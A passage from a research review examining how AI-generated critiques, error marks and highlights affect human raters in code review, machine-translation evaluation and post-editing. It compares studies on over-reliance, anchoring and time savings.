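| Distinct lines with comments, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

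Developers who were given GPT-4 reviews submitted longer reviews but did not find more of the planted problems. GPT-4 had already listed 42% of those problems on average. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as unassisted developers did, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, which implies that they found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough, since it mixes a mean with medians and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people. Still, the result is close to that of the rater in the worked example who stops looking beyond the flags. The developers with GPT-4 reviews also commented on fewer distinct lines in total, and Tufano and colleagues concluded that they had focused on the places the AI pointed to.

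The reviews that started from the complete list complicate this conclusion. Those developers added an average of 5.6 problems of their own, about as many as unassisted developers found beyond the planted ones (they reported 7.7 problems, of which roughly two were planted). Reviewers may have more energy to keep looking when a draft has four comments rather than nine. But the four comments were also all correct, and the experiment did not vary length and quality separately.

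Much of what GPT-4 added was minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the additional problems it reported at 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. Pre-filling the review did not save time, even when the draft was complete, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments, but they did not test this order.

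The results are compatible with OpenAI's. In both experiments, the finished reviews covered about as many problems as the AI drafts. CriticGPT found more problems than the contractors did alone, so its drafts improved their reviews. GPT-4 found slightly fewer of the planted problems than unassisted developers did, so its drafts did not help developers find more of them.

### From better critiques to better judgments

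A more comprehensive critique is useful in training only if it leads the rater to a better judgment. The re-review of "flawless" ChatGPT answers comes closest to showing that critiques do this. Raters marked down 24% of the answers with critiques and 6% without. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic claimed a problem, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how often it did. If it did so in a quarter of all the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, no more than second raters found unaided.

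Most of these answers were not code, so the critic was useful outside the task it was trained for. For this test the researchers used CriticGPT without the search, so that it could report no fault. The reward model's score could also help decide which answers to re-examine. When a critique scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to see a made-up one. A developer can use the score to choose answers for review without showing it to raters.

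In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues measured contractors' judgments directly, and the critic did not significantly help. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, each with a critique. They had twenty minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing time. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but generated only one critique of each solution. They also used an early critic without the search, so the result provides little evidence about the later critiques with four highlights.

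OpenAI did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings writes better code. The researchers assumed it would, because raters who catch more bugs should produce better training data, but they warned that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. CriticGPT without the search had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If raters seldom add to a pre-filled critique, the training data will tend to leave out the same errors.

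## Error spans marked in advance in translation evaluation

In some studies of machine translation evaluation, an AI highlights suspect words in a translation and labels each highlight a minor or major error. It gives no reasons, whereas OpenAI's critic models wrote comments that raters could dispute. Raters correct the highlights and labels, then score the translation.

The format grew out of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where companies and research groups submit translation systems and people judge their translations. The best systems are now so close in quality that ranking them takes many judgments from well-paid professionals.

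### Marking first, scoring second

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe the method without AI help. A rater sees a document and its translation side by side, divided into segments, and works through each segment in three steps:

1. The rater highlights every error. Rough boundaries are good enough. If the translation leaves something out, the rater highlights a special word, "[missing]", so omissions can be marked too.
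2. The rater labels each span. A minor error is one of style, grammar or word choice, while a major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to use.
3. The rater scores the segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect).

One translation of a sentence about planting vegetables turned chard into "Schmalz", German for lard, and collards into ordinary cabbages, and the rater gave it a score of 17.

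An older method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also asks for the category of each error and usually calculates the score from the marks:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

The formula gives a segment with two major errors a score of −10. If the same text and translation appeared twice in a row, the score would be −20, although the quality would be the same. The formula also penalises a single mistake twice if it affects two words. Asking raters for a separate score lets them allow for these problems, and having just marked the errors helps them choose it. Rankings based on these scores matched those of independent experts better than rankings calculated from the same raters' error marks. The method typically took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM.

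### GPT-4's marks as a starting point

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark the errors first. Using their prompt, GEMBA, it listed the errors in a translation with their categories and severities, but raters saw only the spans and severities. The raters, 21 professional translators who were all native speakers of German, corrected the marks on English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign and chose the scores themselves. The material was 207 segments, averaging 18 words, in 12 machine translations and one human translation.

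Zouhar and colleagues wanted an AI that would flag too much rather than too little, because a translator can delete a false flag faster than they can scan a whole translation for an error the AI missed. High recall matters most for translators who only skim the unmarked text, like the rater in the worked example who stops looking outside the marked spans. Translators who check every word anyway gain little from extra flags and lose time on the false ones.

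GPT-4's recall looks high only when compared with raters who marked very few errors. It marked 1.51 errors per segment, while WMT's MQM experts marked 3.37 on a largely overlapping set of translations. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) also found in *MQM Re-Annotation* that professional raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as two AI markers, one of which was GEMBA with GPT-4. Newer models still locate errors poorly. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best systems at WMT's 2025 campaign scored 9–13% on a character-level measure that combines precision and recall, while human raters scored 47%.

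The main results were as follows.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share of spans rated major | 37% | 46% |
| Mean score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per span | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Agreement between raters on scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Raters' agreement with their own scores two months later | 0.222 | 0.486 |

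The agreement figures are rank correlations, on which 1 would mean that two sets of scores put the segments in exactly the same order.

The two columns differ in their raters as well as in the AI marks. The figures of 0.45 spans and 81.8 points match those from the first run of Kocmi and colleagues' earlier experiment, which used eight bilingual raters. In a second run, also without AI, ten translators from another supplier marked 1.00 spans per segment and gave a mean score of 84.5. Changing the raters was therefore enough to double the number of marks. The AI-assisted translators marked about 3.6 times as many errors as the bilingual raters, but only about 1.6 times as many as the unassisted translators. Their lower scores are harder to attribute to the change of raters, because the unassisted translators gave higher scores than the bilingual raters despite marking more errors. Zouhar and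 colleagues suggest that the ready-made marks drew attention to the translations' faults.

The halved time per span also overstates the savings. A translator who leaves a correct AI mark in place adds a span to the count without marking anything, so the figure partly reflects how many marks GPT-4 supplied. It also depends on how the times are averaged, since dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 spans gives about 129 seconds, not the reported 71. Time per segment is a better guide to cost, and it fell by only 10%. Riley and colleagues found similarly small savings, 12% for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% for English-to-German. Raters still have to read the source and the translation even when the errors are already marked.

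### What the translators changed

The translators left most of GPT-4's error annotations unchanged. Where it had flagged one error in a segment, they removed the flag 28% of the time and added nothing 81% of the time. The published breakdown implies that they made no edits in about 65% of segments.

Raters could change a mark's severity by clicking on it, and did so in about 12% of cases. They raised the severity in 60% of these changes and lowered it in 40%. Moving a mark took longer, because they had to delete it and draw a new one. Even so, they moved 13% of marks by five characters or less, and 23% by twenty or less. When they resized a mark, they usually made it smaller. Repositioning a mark doesn't directly affect the score, so the researchers suggest telling raters to leave a mark alone if it is roughly in the right place.

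Raters could easily change the severity labels, but the share of errors labeled major hardly changed. GPT-4 rated 45% of its errors major, and the share was 46% after raters corrected its annotations. In the two unassisted runs, raters had rated only 37% and 32% of their errors major. The additional errors in the corrected set may have been more serious, or the raters may have adopted GPT-4's standard. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing the same spans with and without severity labels, which the researchers did not do.

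Zouhar and colleagues' translators finished with only 8% more errors than GPT-4 had marked. Riley and colleagues' raters, professional translators who regularly do MQM work, changed much more. They kept about 48% of the AI's marks, deleted 25–29% and altered the rest. For every AI mark, they also added an average of 1.7 new errors in Chinese-to-English translations and 2.0 in English-to-German. These averages imply that they finished with roughly 2.5 and 2.8 times as many errors as the AI had marked. Raters working without the AI's marks had found 2.7 times as many, so the marks apparently did not stop Riley and colleagues' raters from searching for other errors.

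Experience probably explains some of the difference. A rater used to finding several errors in a paragraph will notice that a draft with only one mark looks incomplete. But Riley and colleagues' raters had also annotated the same translations before, without the AI marks, and may have remembered some of the errors.

### Errors the AI left unmarked

To check whether translators were relying too much on GPT-4, the researchers planted unmarked errors. They replaced part of a translation with random words, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". GPT-4's mark on "He", which should have been "They", remained, but the random words had no mark. Every 100 segments included 12 such checks, and each translator saw both the damaged and the original version at different points.

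| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version had more marks than the original | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version had a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |

Translators with AI help marked the nonsense more often, so they were evidently reading text that GPT-4 had not flagged. But they were less likely to score the damaged version below the original, and WMT ranks systems by these scores. When GPT-4 had marked errors first, the original versions already had more marks and lower scores, so the mean score fell by only 23 points between the original and damaged versions, compared with 27 without AI marks. The translators may have noticed the nonsense and treated it as one more error among several.

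Neither result shows much about whether raters rely too much on the marks when errors are subtle. Any attentive reader can see that squirrels don't belong in the sentence, but noticing a fluent mistranslation requires comparing it with the source. As in the main results, the unassisted raters were different people, which weakens the comparison. Zouhar and colleagues found no sign that translators became complacent over time, since they made about as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning. But the translators could have relied on the marks too much from the start.

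The planted errors also affected how the next document was treated. Translators accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document before one with planted errors and 73% in the document after it. Zouhar and colleagues call this a slight decrease in trust. They did not separate correct marks from false ones, so the translators may have been rejecting more false marks, which would be an improvement, or more correct ones, which would lose some of the benefit of the AI marks. Developers who use such checks to test attention will probably also make raters warier of the AI.

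Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would keep false error marks. In one document per language pair, they marked as major errors random stretches of one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked. They mixed these with one rater's real marks and didn't tell the new raters where the marks came from. The researchers expected raters to keep almost none of the false marks. On average, raters kept 12.8% unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German, compared with the 20% assumed in the worked example. Raters varied widely. The medians were 8.8% and 13.5%, but one rater kept 78.8%. A developer could plant a few false marks to identify such raters, though random marks are presumably easier to reject than the plausible mistakes an AI makes.

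### Agreement and shared anchoring

Zouhar and colleagues present the higher agreement between raters, 0.533 compared with 0.376, as evidence of better judgment. They concede that agreement on the marks is inflated because both raters start from the same ones, but point out that only people choose the scores. However, the raters can see the marks when they choose the scores. If GPT-4 flags a correct phrase as a major error and two translators both take off ten points for it, their scores agree more closely even though both are wrong.

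The agreement figure for unassisted raters may also be unusually low. Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement between their bilingual raters and the translators from the other supplier, and these two groups marked errors at very different rates. If Zouhar and colleagues used the same two runs as their baseline, some of the improvement comes from comparing translators with other translators rather than with bilingual raters.

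On individual segments, the scores of raters who saw GPT-4's marks correlated at 0.292 with those of WMT's MQM experts, compared with about 0.24 for raters who never saw the marks. This is some evidence that the marks improved the scores. But in the earlier experiment, unassisted translators had also come slightly closer to the experts than bilingual raters had. Assisted and unassisted scores matched the experts' overall ranking of systems about equally well.

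Riley and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used the same raters with and without AI marks. Their reference was a set of marks that other people had made and then revised without AI. In nearly every comparison, raters came closer to this reference when they started from AI marks than when they started from scratch. For English-to-German, they agreed with the reference on which of two translations was better 63% of the time with AI marks, compared with 58–60% without them. Shared anchoring on the AI can't explain this, since the reference raters had not seen its marks. A second reading might explain it, because the raters had already annotated these translations once, and raters who only revised their own marks added 30–41% more errors. No group annotated the translations a second time from scratch, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of AI marks from that of a second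 reading.

Zouhar and colleagues also tested how few segments they needed to rank the systems. They drew small random samples and counted how often two systems came out in the same order as in the full data. Their argument uses a simple model of a score:

score = quality of the system − difficulty of the segment + rater's error

When two systems translate the same segments, the difficulty of the segments cancels out of the comparison. If rating errors are random, averaging over more segments reduces their effect, so raters who make smaller errors need fewer segments to reach a stable ranking. With ten segments, the ratings put 84.4% of system pairs in the right order with AI marks and 81.9% without. The researchers estimate that 2,000 assisted judgments would be as reliable as 2,500 unassisted ones.

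The model assumes that errors don't favour any system. If they do, each score contains a bias that more segments will not remove, and a small sample will give the same wrong order as the full data. GPT-4's marks, with no human correction, got 85.7% of pairs right by this measure, more than either group of people. Zouhar and colleagues explain that GPT-4 behaves like a single rater, so there is no disagreement between raters. Stability therefore can't show whether the AI has made the ranking more accurate.

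There was a sign of bias in the rankings. GPT-4's marks and the assisted translators' scores both put the same system first, and that system used GPT-4 to translate. WMT's experts had put the human translation clearly ahead of every machine. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours systems built on the model that marks the errors. They suggest using two different models to produce the marks and advise against using the assisted scores to test automatic measures of translation quality. If developers build a critic on the same model as the assistant they are training, the critic may overlook the assistant's typical errors, and raters who start from the critic's marks may then approve them.

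### Skipping segments with no flags

GPT-4 found no errors in 23.8% of segments. The translators also marked none in 88% of these and gave them an average score of 95. Zouhar and colleagues therefore asked whether people needed to see such segments. Filtering them out would remove whole items from a rater's work, unlike the filters used in code review, which remove individual flags.

They tried two versions on the data they had already collected. In one, they automatically scored every unflagged segment 100. In the other, they removed a source segment for all systems if GPT-4 had found no errors in most of its translations. Either way, the order changed for only one of 78 pairs of systems, and raters would have had almost 25% fewer segments to judge. The time saved could be smaller if unflagged segments are quicker than average to check.

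If GPT-4 overlooks errors in its own translations, the version that assigns automatic scores of 100 gives GPT-4 a disproportionate share of them. The version that removes a source segment for all systems avoids this, although the AI still influences which segments count.

Skipping unflagged segments misses few errors, judging by the translators' own marks. They found something to mark in 12% of unflagged segments, or about 3% of all segments. But the absence of marks may have persuaded them that these translations were clean. An independent check would have given the unflagged segments to raters who didn't know what GPT-4 had decided. A few missed errors do little harm when ranking systems if the errors are spread evenly. They would matter more in training, especially if they were all of one kind.

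### WMT in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes raters marking the errors themselves, using Error Span Annotation for most language pairs and MQM for two. As far as this account shows, WMT's 2025 campaign did not adopt AI marks. To save money, the organisers chose the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. This focuses the work on texts that help distinguish the systems, without needing an AI to decide which translations are free of errors. The organisers also dropped the planted errors, which they considered expensive and unreliable. Instead, all raters for a language completed one common task so that the organisers could compare their habits.

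The campaign gives a reason for caution about showing raters AI marks. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained with automatic evaluators including a version of GEMBA, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human raters ranked it considerably lower overall and gave its Egyptian Arabic translations an average of 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for a human translator. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mistake that the organisers think automatic measures would probably miss. Raters who started from GEMBA's marks might still have noticed it, but the marks would not have helped them and might have falsely reassured them.

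For 2026, the organisers moved to an annotation tool that offers AI marks as an option. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) lists this option alongside ordinary Error Span Annotation, MQM and plain scoring. In its description of the main translation task, WMT (2026) announced "contrastive human evaluation" but left the exact protocol open. A WMT page updated in July specifies contrastive Error Span Annotation, in which raters see several translations of the same text together, and doesn't mention marks made in advance. WMT has also asked participants to detect error-free segments automatically, which skipping relies on. The 2026 conference is due to meet on 28 and 29 October. Neither year's published material reports results from raters who started with AI marks, so the evidence for the method still comes from the experiments on WMT's 2023 translations.

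## Highlights shown to professional translators who correct text

Translation companies often have a machine translate a text and then pay a translator to correct it, a job called post-editing. AI highlights could help the translator find the errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared highlights from three sources with no highlights, and every translator worked in the same interface. The study of GPT-4's error marks had only one source of marks, and its assisted and unassisted raters came from different groups.

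### Four conditions in one interface

A translation model called NLLB translated English texts into Italian and Dutch. The main task had 325 segments with about 6,800 English words, half of them from social media posts and half from biomedical abstracts. The translators saw the English and the translation side by side under one of four conditions:

- No highlights.
- Highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty. The model processed the text ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and the highlights marked words whose probability varied most between runs.
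- Highlights from XCOMET-XXL, an error detector trained on translation errors that people had marked.
- Highlights based on human edits. Three other translators had already corrected the same texts, and the highlights marked passages that at least two of them had changed.

Two colours distinguished minor from major errors, but their meaning varied by condition. For the trained detector, they showed predicted severity. For the human edits, a passage counted as minor if two of the three earlier editors had changed it and as major if all three had. This measures agreement among editors rather than harm, since all three could correct a clumsy phrase while only two noticed a wrong dose. A highlight disappeared when the translator edited the word, and a button removed all the highlights in a segment.

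Twenty-four professional translators did the main task, twelve for each language. They first edited a few texts with the detector's highlights, and the researchers used this warm-up to sort them into fast, average and slow groups. For each language, the researchers then assigned one translator from each group to each condition, so every condition had three translators per language. After the main task, everyone edited a few more texts without highlights. Other translators marked the remaining errors in 148 of the segments and gave each segment a score from 0 to 100.

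The researchers also inserted 13 critical errors before they produced the highlights. One error removed the "no" from "no significant differences were found", and another replaced the name of an enzyme. Others swapped numbers or corrupted acronyms.

Sarti and colleagues used XCOMET-XXL to choose documents in which it found between 3 and 20 errors and highlighted no more than 30% of the words, so the texts were not a random sample. In ordinary work, translators would also receive documents with no highlights and heavily highlighted ones.

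### Edits inside and outside the highlights

To see whether translators edited where the highlights were, the researchers calculated the chance of an edit given a highlight, P(edit | highlight). This is the share of highlighted characters that translators changed. They divided it by the same share for the rest of the text:

ratio = P(edit | highlight) ÷ P(edit | no highlight)

Italian translators who saw highlights based on human edits changed 37% of the highlighted characters and about 8% of the others, a ratio of 4.62. The 37% understates how often they acted on a highlight, because correcting only the ending of a highlighted word changes few of its characters.

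The ratio may be high because the highlights mark passages that translators would have changed anyway, or because translators change passages when they see them highlighted. To separate these effects, Sarti and colleagues took the edits of the translators who saw no highlights and worked out where the highlights would have fallen, a method they call projection.

In the Italian example, translators without highlights changed 18% of the characters that the human-based highlights would have covered and 3% of the rest, a ratio of 6. Randomly placed highlights gave a ratio of 1.2, so the human-based ones marked passages that translators tend to change. But translators who could see the human-based highlights changed 37% of the highlighted characters, about twice the share changed by those who couldn't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seeing the highlights caused about half of the edits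 inside them.

Projection can't show whether the additional edits were improvements. A highlight might help a translator catch an error they would have missed, or it might prompt them to rewrite a correct phrase. The method also assumes that the two groups would have edited similarly without highlights. The table gives the percentage of characters that translators changed. The figures for text outside the highlights are calculated from the published ratios.

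| Language and source of highlights | Inside, highlights shown | Inside, not shown | Outside, highlights shown | Outside, not shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, human edits | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, human edits | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
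| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

Italian translators with highlights changed 12–16% of all characters, compared with 5% for those without. Edits outside the highlights grew faster than edits inside them. The highlights may have made translators more suspicious of the whole text, or the translators who saw them may have been people who usually edit more.

Dutch translators with highlights edited 9–11% of characters, about a third less than the 14% edited by those without. The two groups changed roughly the same share of the text that the highlights covered, and most of the drop was in the rest of the text. The translators with highlights seem to have behaved like the rater in the worked example who stops checking text that isn't flagged. Sarti and colleagues say the contrast between the languages was consistent across translators and suggest that cultural factors may have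 contributed to it.

The paper's breakdown by speed offers a simpler explanation for the Dutch decline, which depends on one translator who edited a great deal without highlights. Each speed group had only one translator without highlights, so the breakdown gives figures for individual translators. Among the Dutch translators without highlights, the one of average speed changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text. The other two averaged about 9% overall, no more than the translators with highlights. The Italian increase is more robust because it appears in all three speed groups.

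### Speed

No condition was consistently faster. Translators who were fast in the warm-up generally stayed fast, whichever highlights they received. A statistical model of editing times explained 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and the segment, but only 41% without them. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights made the Italian translators faster, but the model's coefficients for editing time are positive for Italian translators with highlights, which would mean slower editing. Times also increased with the proportion of text highlighted.

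The effect of highlights on speed seemed to depend on the type of text. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights took longer with them than in the final task without them, up to twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, up to three times faster. The researchers suggest that a highlight in a medical abstract can lead translators to check a technical term, while many problems in social media posts are stylistic and quick to fix. But the final task was short, with only 16 biomedical segments, and by then the translators had more practice.

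### Errors corrected and errors left

The benefit was clearest for the planted errors. The table also includes the errors that other translators later found in the 148 checked segments, averaged over the three translators in each condition.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited translation | – | – | 150 | 134 |
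| No highlights | – | 44% | 98 | 101 |
| Human edits | 65% | 63% | 44 | 120 |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 119 | 84 |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% | 99 | 134 |

Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors. They mean percentage points; the relative increase is about 40%. Translators with highlights each corrected about eight of the 13 errors, compared with just under six for those without.

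Much of this gain comes from a single document with three corrupted acronyms, which none of the six translators without highlights corrected. These errors account for about 60% of the gain from human-based highlights and from model uncertainty, and about 40% of the gain from the trained detector. Without them, the improvement is 8 to 13 points. One of the acronyms had no human-based highlight in either language, yet translators shown human-based highlights still corrected it 58% of the time. Nearby highlights may have made them check the sentence more carefully, or these translators may have been people who check acronyms anyway.

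Highlights based on model uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators left 40% of these errors uncorrected. In the most worrying case, a missing "no", only two of the six translators with these highlights restored the word, compared with three of the six without highlights. The highlights could mark "significant differences" but not the missing word, which a reasoned critique could have named.

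The perfect score for model uncertainty probably exaggerates its usefulness. The translation model had not written the planted words, so its uncertainty about them was to be expected, but it may be confident about its own mistakes. The researchers also measured how well each method picked out the passages that the earlier editors had agreed to change, using average precision, a score between 0 and 1. Model uncertainty scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, the trained detector scored 0.16 and 0.19, and individual human editors averaged 0.53 and 0.55.

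Another planted error, an unwarranted addition, may show over-reliance on the highlights. The trained detector missed it in both languages, and only three of the six translators who saw that detector's highlights removed it, compared with all six who worked without highlights. The difference could easily be chance, since it comes from one error and twelve translators.

The results for ordinary errors are less favourable and vary by language. Italian translators with human-based highlights left fewer than half as many errors as those without highlights, but Dutch translators with the same kind of highlights left more errors than those without. Italian translators who saw highlights based on model uncertainty edited more than twice as much as those without highlights, yet left more errors, so counting edits would be a misleading way to measure the benefit. Editing greatly improved the 0–100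 scores in every condition, with small differences between conditions.

### What the translators thought

After the main task, most translators rated the highlights as reasonably accurate but not useful. They said the highlights did not make them faster, improve the quality of their work, influence their edits, or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because they had noticed unmarked errors.

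Translators rated highlights based on human edits hardly any better than automatic ones, although the human-based highlights matched their own edits more closely. Highlights based on human edits contained 45% of the characters that Italian translators changed, compared with 21–22% for highlights from an AI. Only one translator with human-based highlights said that they made the work faster and easier. Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate detection may not be enough to make highlights useful to translators, and propose adding suggested edits to justify each highlight. A translator who doesn't see the problem can mistake a correct highlight for a false one if it comes without a reason or a suggestion.

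Translators are well placed to judge whether highlights distract them, but not whether highlights help them. Each translator worked on the main texts only once, so they couldn't know which errors they would have missed under another condition. The benefit was also hard to notice, since translators corrected on average about two more planted errors in roughly 6,800 words. The highlights covered 12–20% of the text, and translators left most of the highlighted characters unchanged, so they could easily remember the interruptions and overlook the extra corrections.

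The translators said the highlights did not influence them. They may have been right for Dutch, but the claim is less convincing for Italian, where edits inside the highlights roughly doubled. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would probably remove the highlights, while one who looked only at the planted errors would keep them. Keeping them is better supported if a missed critical error could do serious harm, as in a medical text, but the evidence is limited.

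The main weakness is that the study had only three translators per condition and language. They edited hundreds of segments, so the results are precise for those three people but not for translators in general. Each translator also stayed in the same condition throughout the main task, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the highlights from personal habits. The short final task without highlights provides a partial check, but it used different and far fewer texts. The study covers two languages and one translation model, and it left out standard tools such as glossaries and spellcheckers to keep the interface equally unfamiliar to everyone.

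### An earlier study of detector accuracy

Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy. Sixteen professional translators and one student each corrected 32 English-to-German segments from Wikipedia. They saw the output of one real error detector and of three simulated ones with higher accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall:

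F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 | Mean helpfulness rating, out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 63.5% | 1.5 |
| Simulated | 75% | 3.25 |
| Simulated | 85% | 7 |
| Simulated | 95% | 8 |

Translators were also faster with the more accurate detectors. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that a detector needs an F1 of at least 80% to be useful, which is between two levels they tested. They had no condition without highlights, so the study can't show how accurate highlights must be to be better than none.

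The final translations were closer to a reference translation when the detector was more accurate, but this was partly a result of the study's design. The researchers simulated the better detectors by taking the correct labels for each word and introducing some mistakes, so the most accurate highlights pointed to the changes needed to match the reference. They acknowledged that people would have to judge the translations to establish whether quality had improved.

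The study also compared a display that coloured each word either red or green with one that used shades between the two to show how certain the detector was. Translators rated the two-colour display higher with the less accurate detectors and the shaded display higher with the more accurate ones. But the researchers had chosen the simulated detectors' certainty values at random within the red or green range. Those shades contained no real information about certainty, so the ratings aren't evidence that such information helps translators.

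Each translator in this study saw all four levels of accuracy within about an hour, which makes differences between the levels easier to notice, while each translator in QE4PE saw only one kind of highlight in the main task. This may be one reason better highlights earned higher ratings in this study but not in QE4PE. The 95% detector may also have been much closer to perfect than the human-based highlights, since even experienced editors agree only partly on what needs changing.

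### Related studies since 2025

No study appears to have repeated QE4PE's four conditions with more translators. The closest test of the same detector is *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), which asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by a bilingual speaker. They judged each of 20 translations twice, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

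One group saw the errors XCOMET-XXL had found, highlighted in three colours by severity, or a message that the AI had found no errors. A second group read a short AI-written assessment of the translation. A third saw the Spanish translated back into English, and a fourth saw questions about the text with answers from both the original and the back-translation. The highlights were the only help that did not significantly improve people's decisions. The questions and answers helped more than the highlights or the written assessment.

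Each kind of help came from a different system and contained different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting, but it suggests that a highlight is of little use to someone who can't check it. The English-speaking participants could see that a Spanish word was suspect but not what was wrong with it, while the back-translation let them compare two English texts. A professional translator can check a highlight against the source, and a rater who understands the work can check one too. A rater judging work beyond their expertise is more like the English speakers.

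Other recent work provides less direct evidence. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), people chose one of nine machine translations to correct, with an automatic quality score displayed beside each. They seem to have overridden the scores frequently. One system ranked second by the automatic scores but middling to low in the final quality assessment. No group worked without scores, so the scores' influence is unknown. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) introduces a correction tool that predicts errors, and compares the workload of using it with that of marking errors by hand in Excel. The two setups differ in their whole interface, not only in the highlights.

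*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) tests error detectors against the edits that translators made in QE4PE. It uses only the edits from the six translators per language who saw no highlights, because QE4PE found that highlights change editing, so the other translators' edits could partly reflect the highlights.

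## Colouring doubtful passages in AI-written code and answers

Unlike translators, programmers who use AI-written code and people who ask a chatbot questions usually have no original text to check a highlight against, so the meaning of a highlight matters more to them. A colour can mark words the model gave a low probability, words that people tend to correct, or claims that disagree with a source, and these criteria often pick out different words.

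### Improbable tokens and wrong tokens

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers who run the model already have these probabilities, so colouring the improbable tokens costs them almost nothing. But an improbable token need not be wrong. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes:

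```
def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

Python's "range" stops just before its second number, so this function leaves out n. The third line should contain "range(1, n + 1)". In a made-up example, the model might have given the name "total" a probability of 40%, because "result" or "s" would have worked equally well. It might have given the faulty end of the range 90%, because programmers often write "range(1, n)". A tool that colours every token below 70% would mark the harmless name and leave the error uncoloured.

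Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested an alternative they call an edit model, which predicts the tokens programmers will change or delete. To build it, they asked nine programmers to correct code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with six working on each task. The edit model highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited.

Another 30 programmers, all employees of a large technology company, then each corrected three short programs. One program had no highlights, one had improbable tokens highlighted, and one had the edit model's highlights, in random order. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters across the three programs.

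In one program that converted numbers to base 7, Codex had added an extra "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0", while the probability method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Edit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time per program (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
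| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers edited | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens, edited by programmers without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished sooner with the edit model's highlights than with the probability highlights. They also finished about 40 seconds sooner than programmers without highlights, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since most programmers in the two slower conditions reached it.

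The two rows on edited tokens use the same reasoning as the projection method in QE4PE. Programmers edited 47% of the tokens the edit model picked out when these were not highlighted, and 65% when they were. Highlighting improbable tokens hardly changed the share of them that programmers edited, so colour alone did not get programmers to rewrite code they saw no reason to change.

This is a best case for the edit model, because Vasconcelos and colleagues built it on the same three programs they used in the test. For new code, a developer would have to train an edit model on records of what users change. Such a model would also miss the errors that raters need the most help with because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, it doesn't learn to highlight a kind of error that people never notice and so never edit.

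### Finding errors with confidence colours

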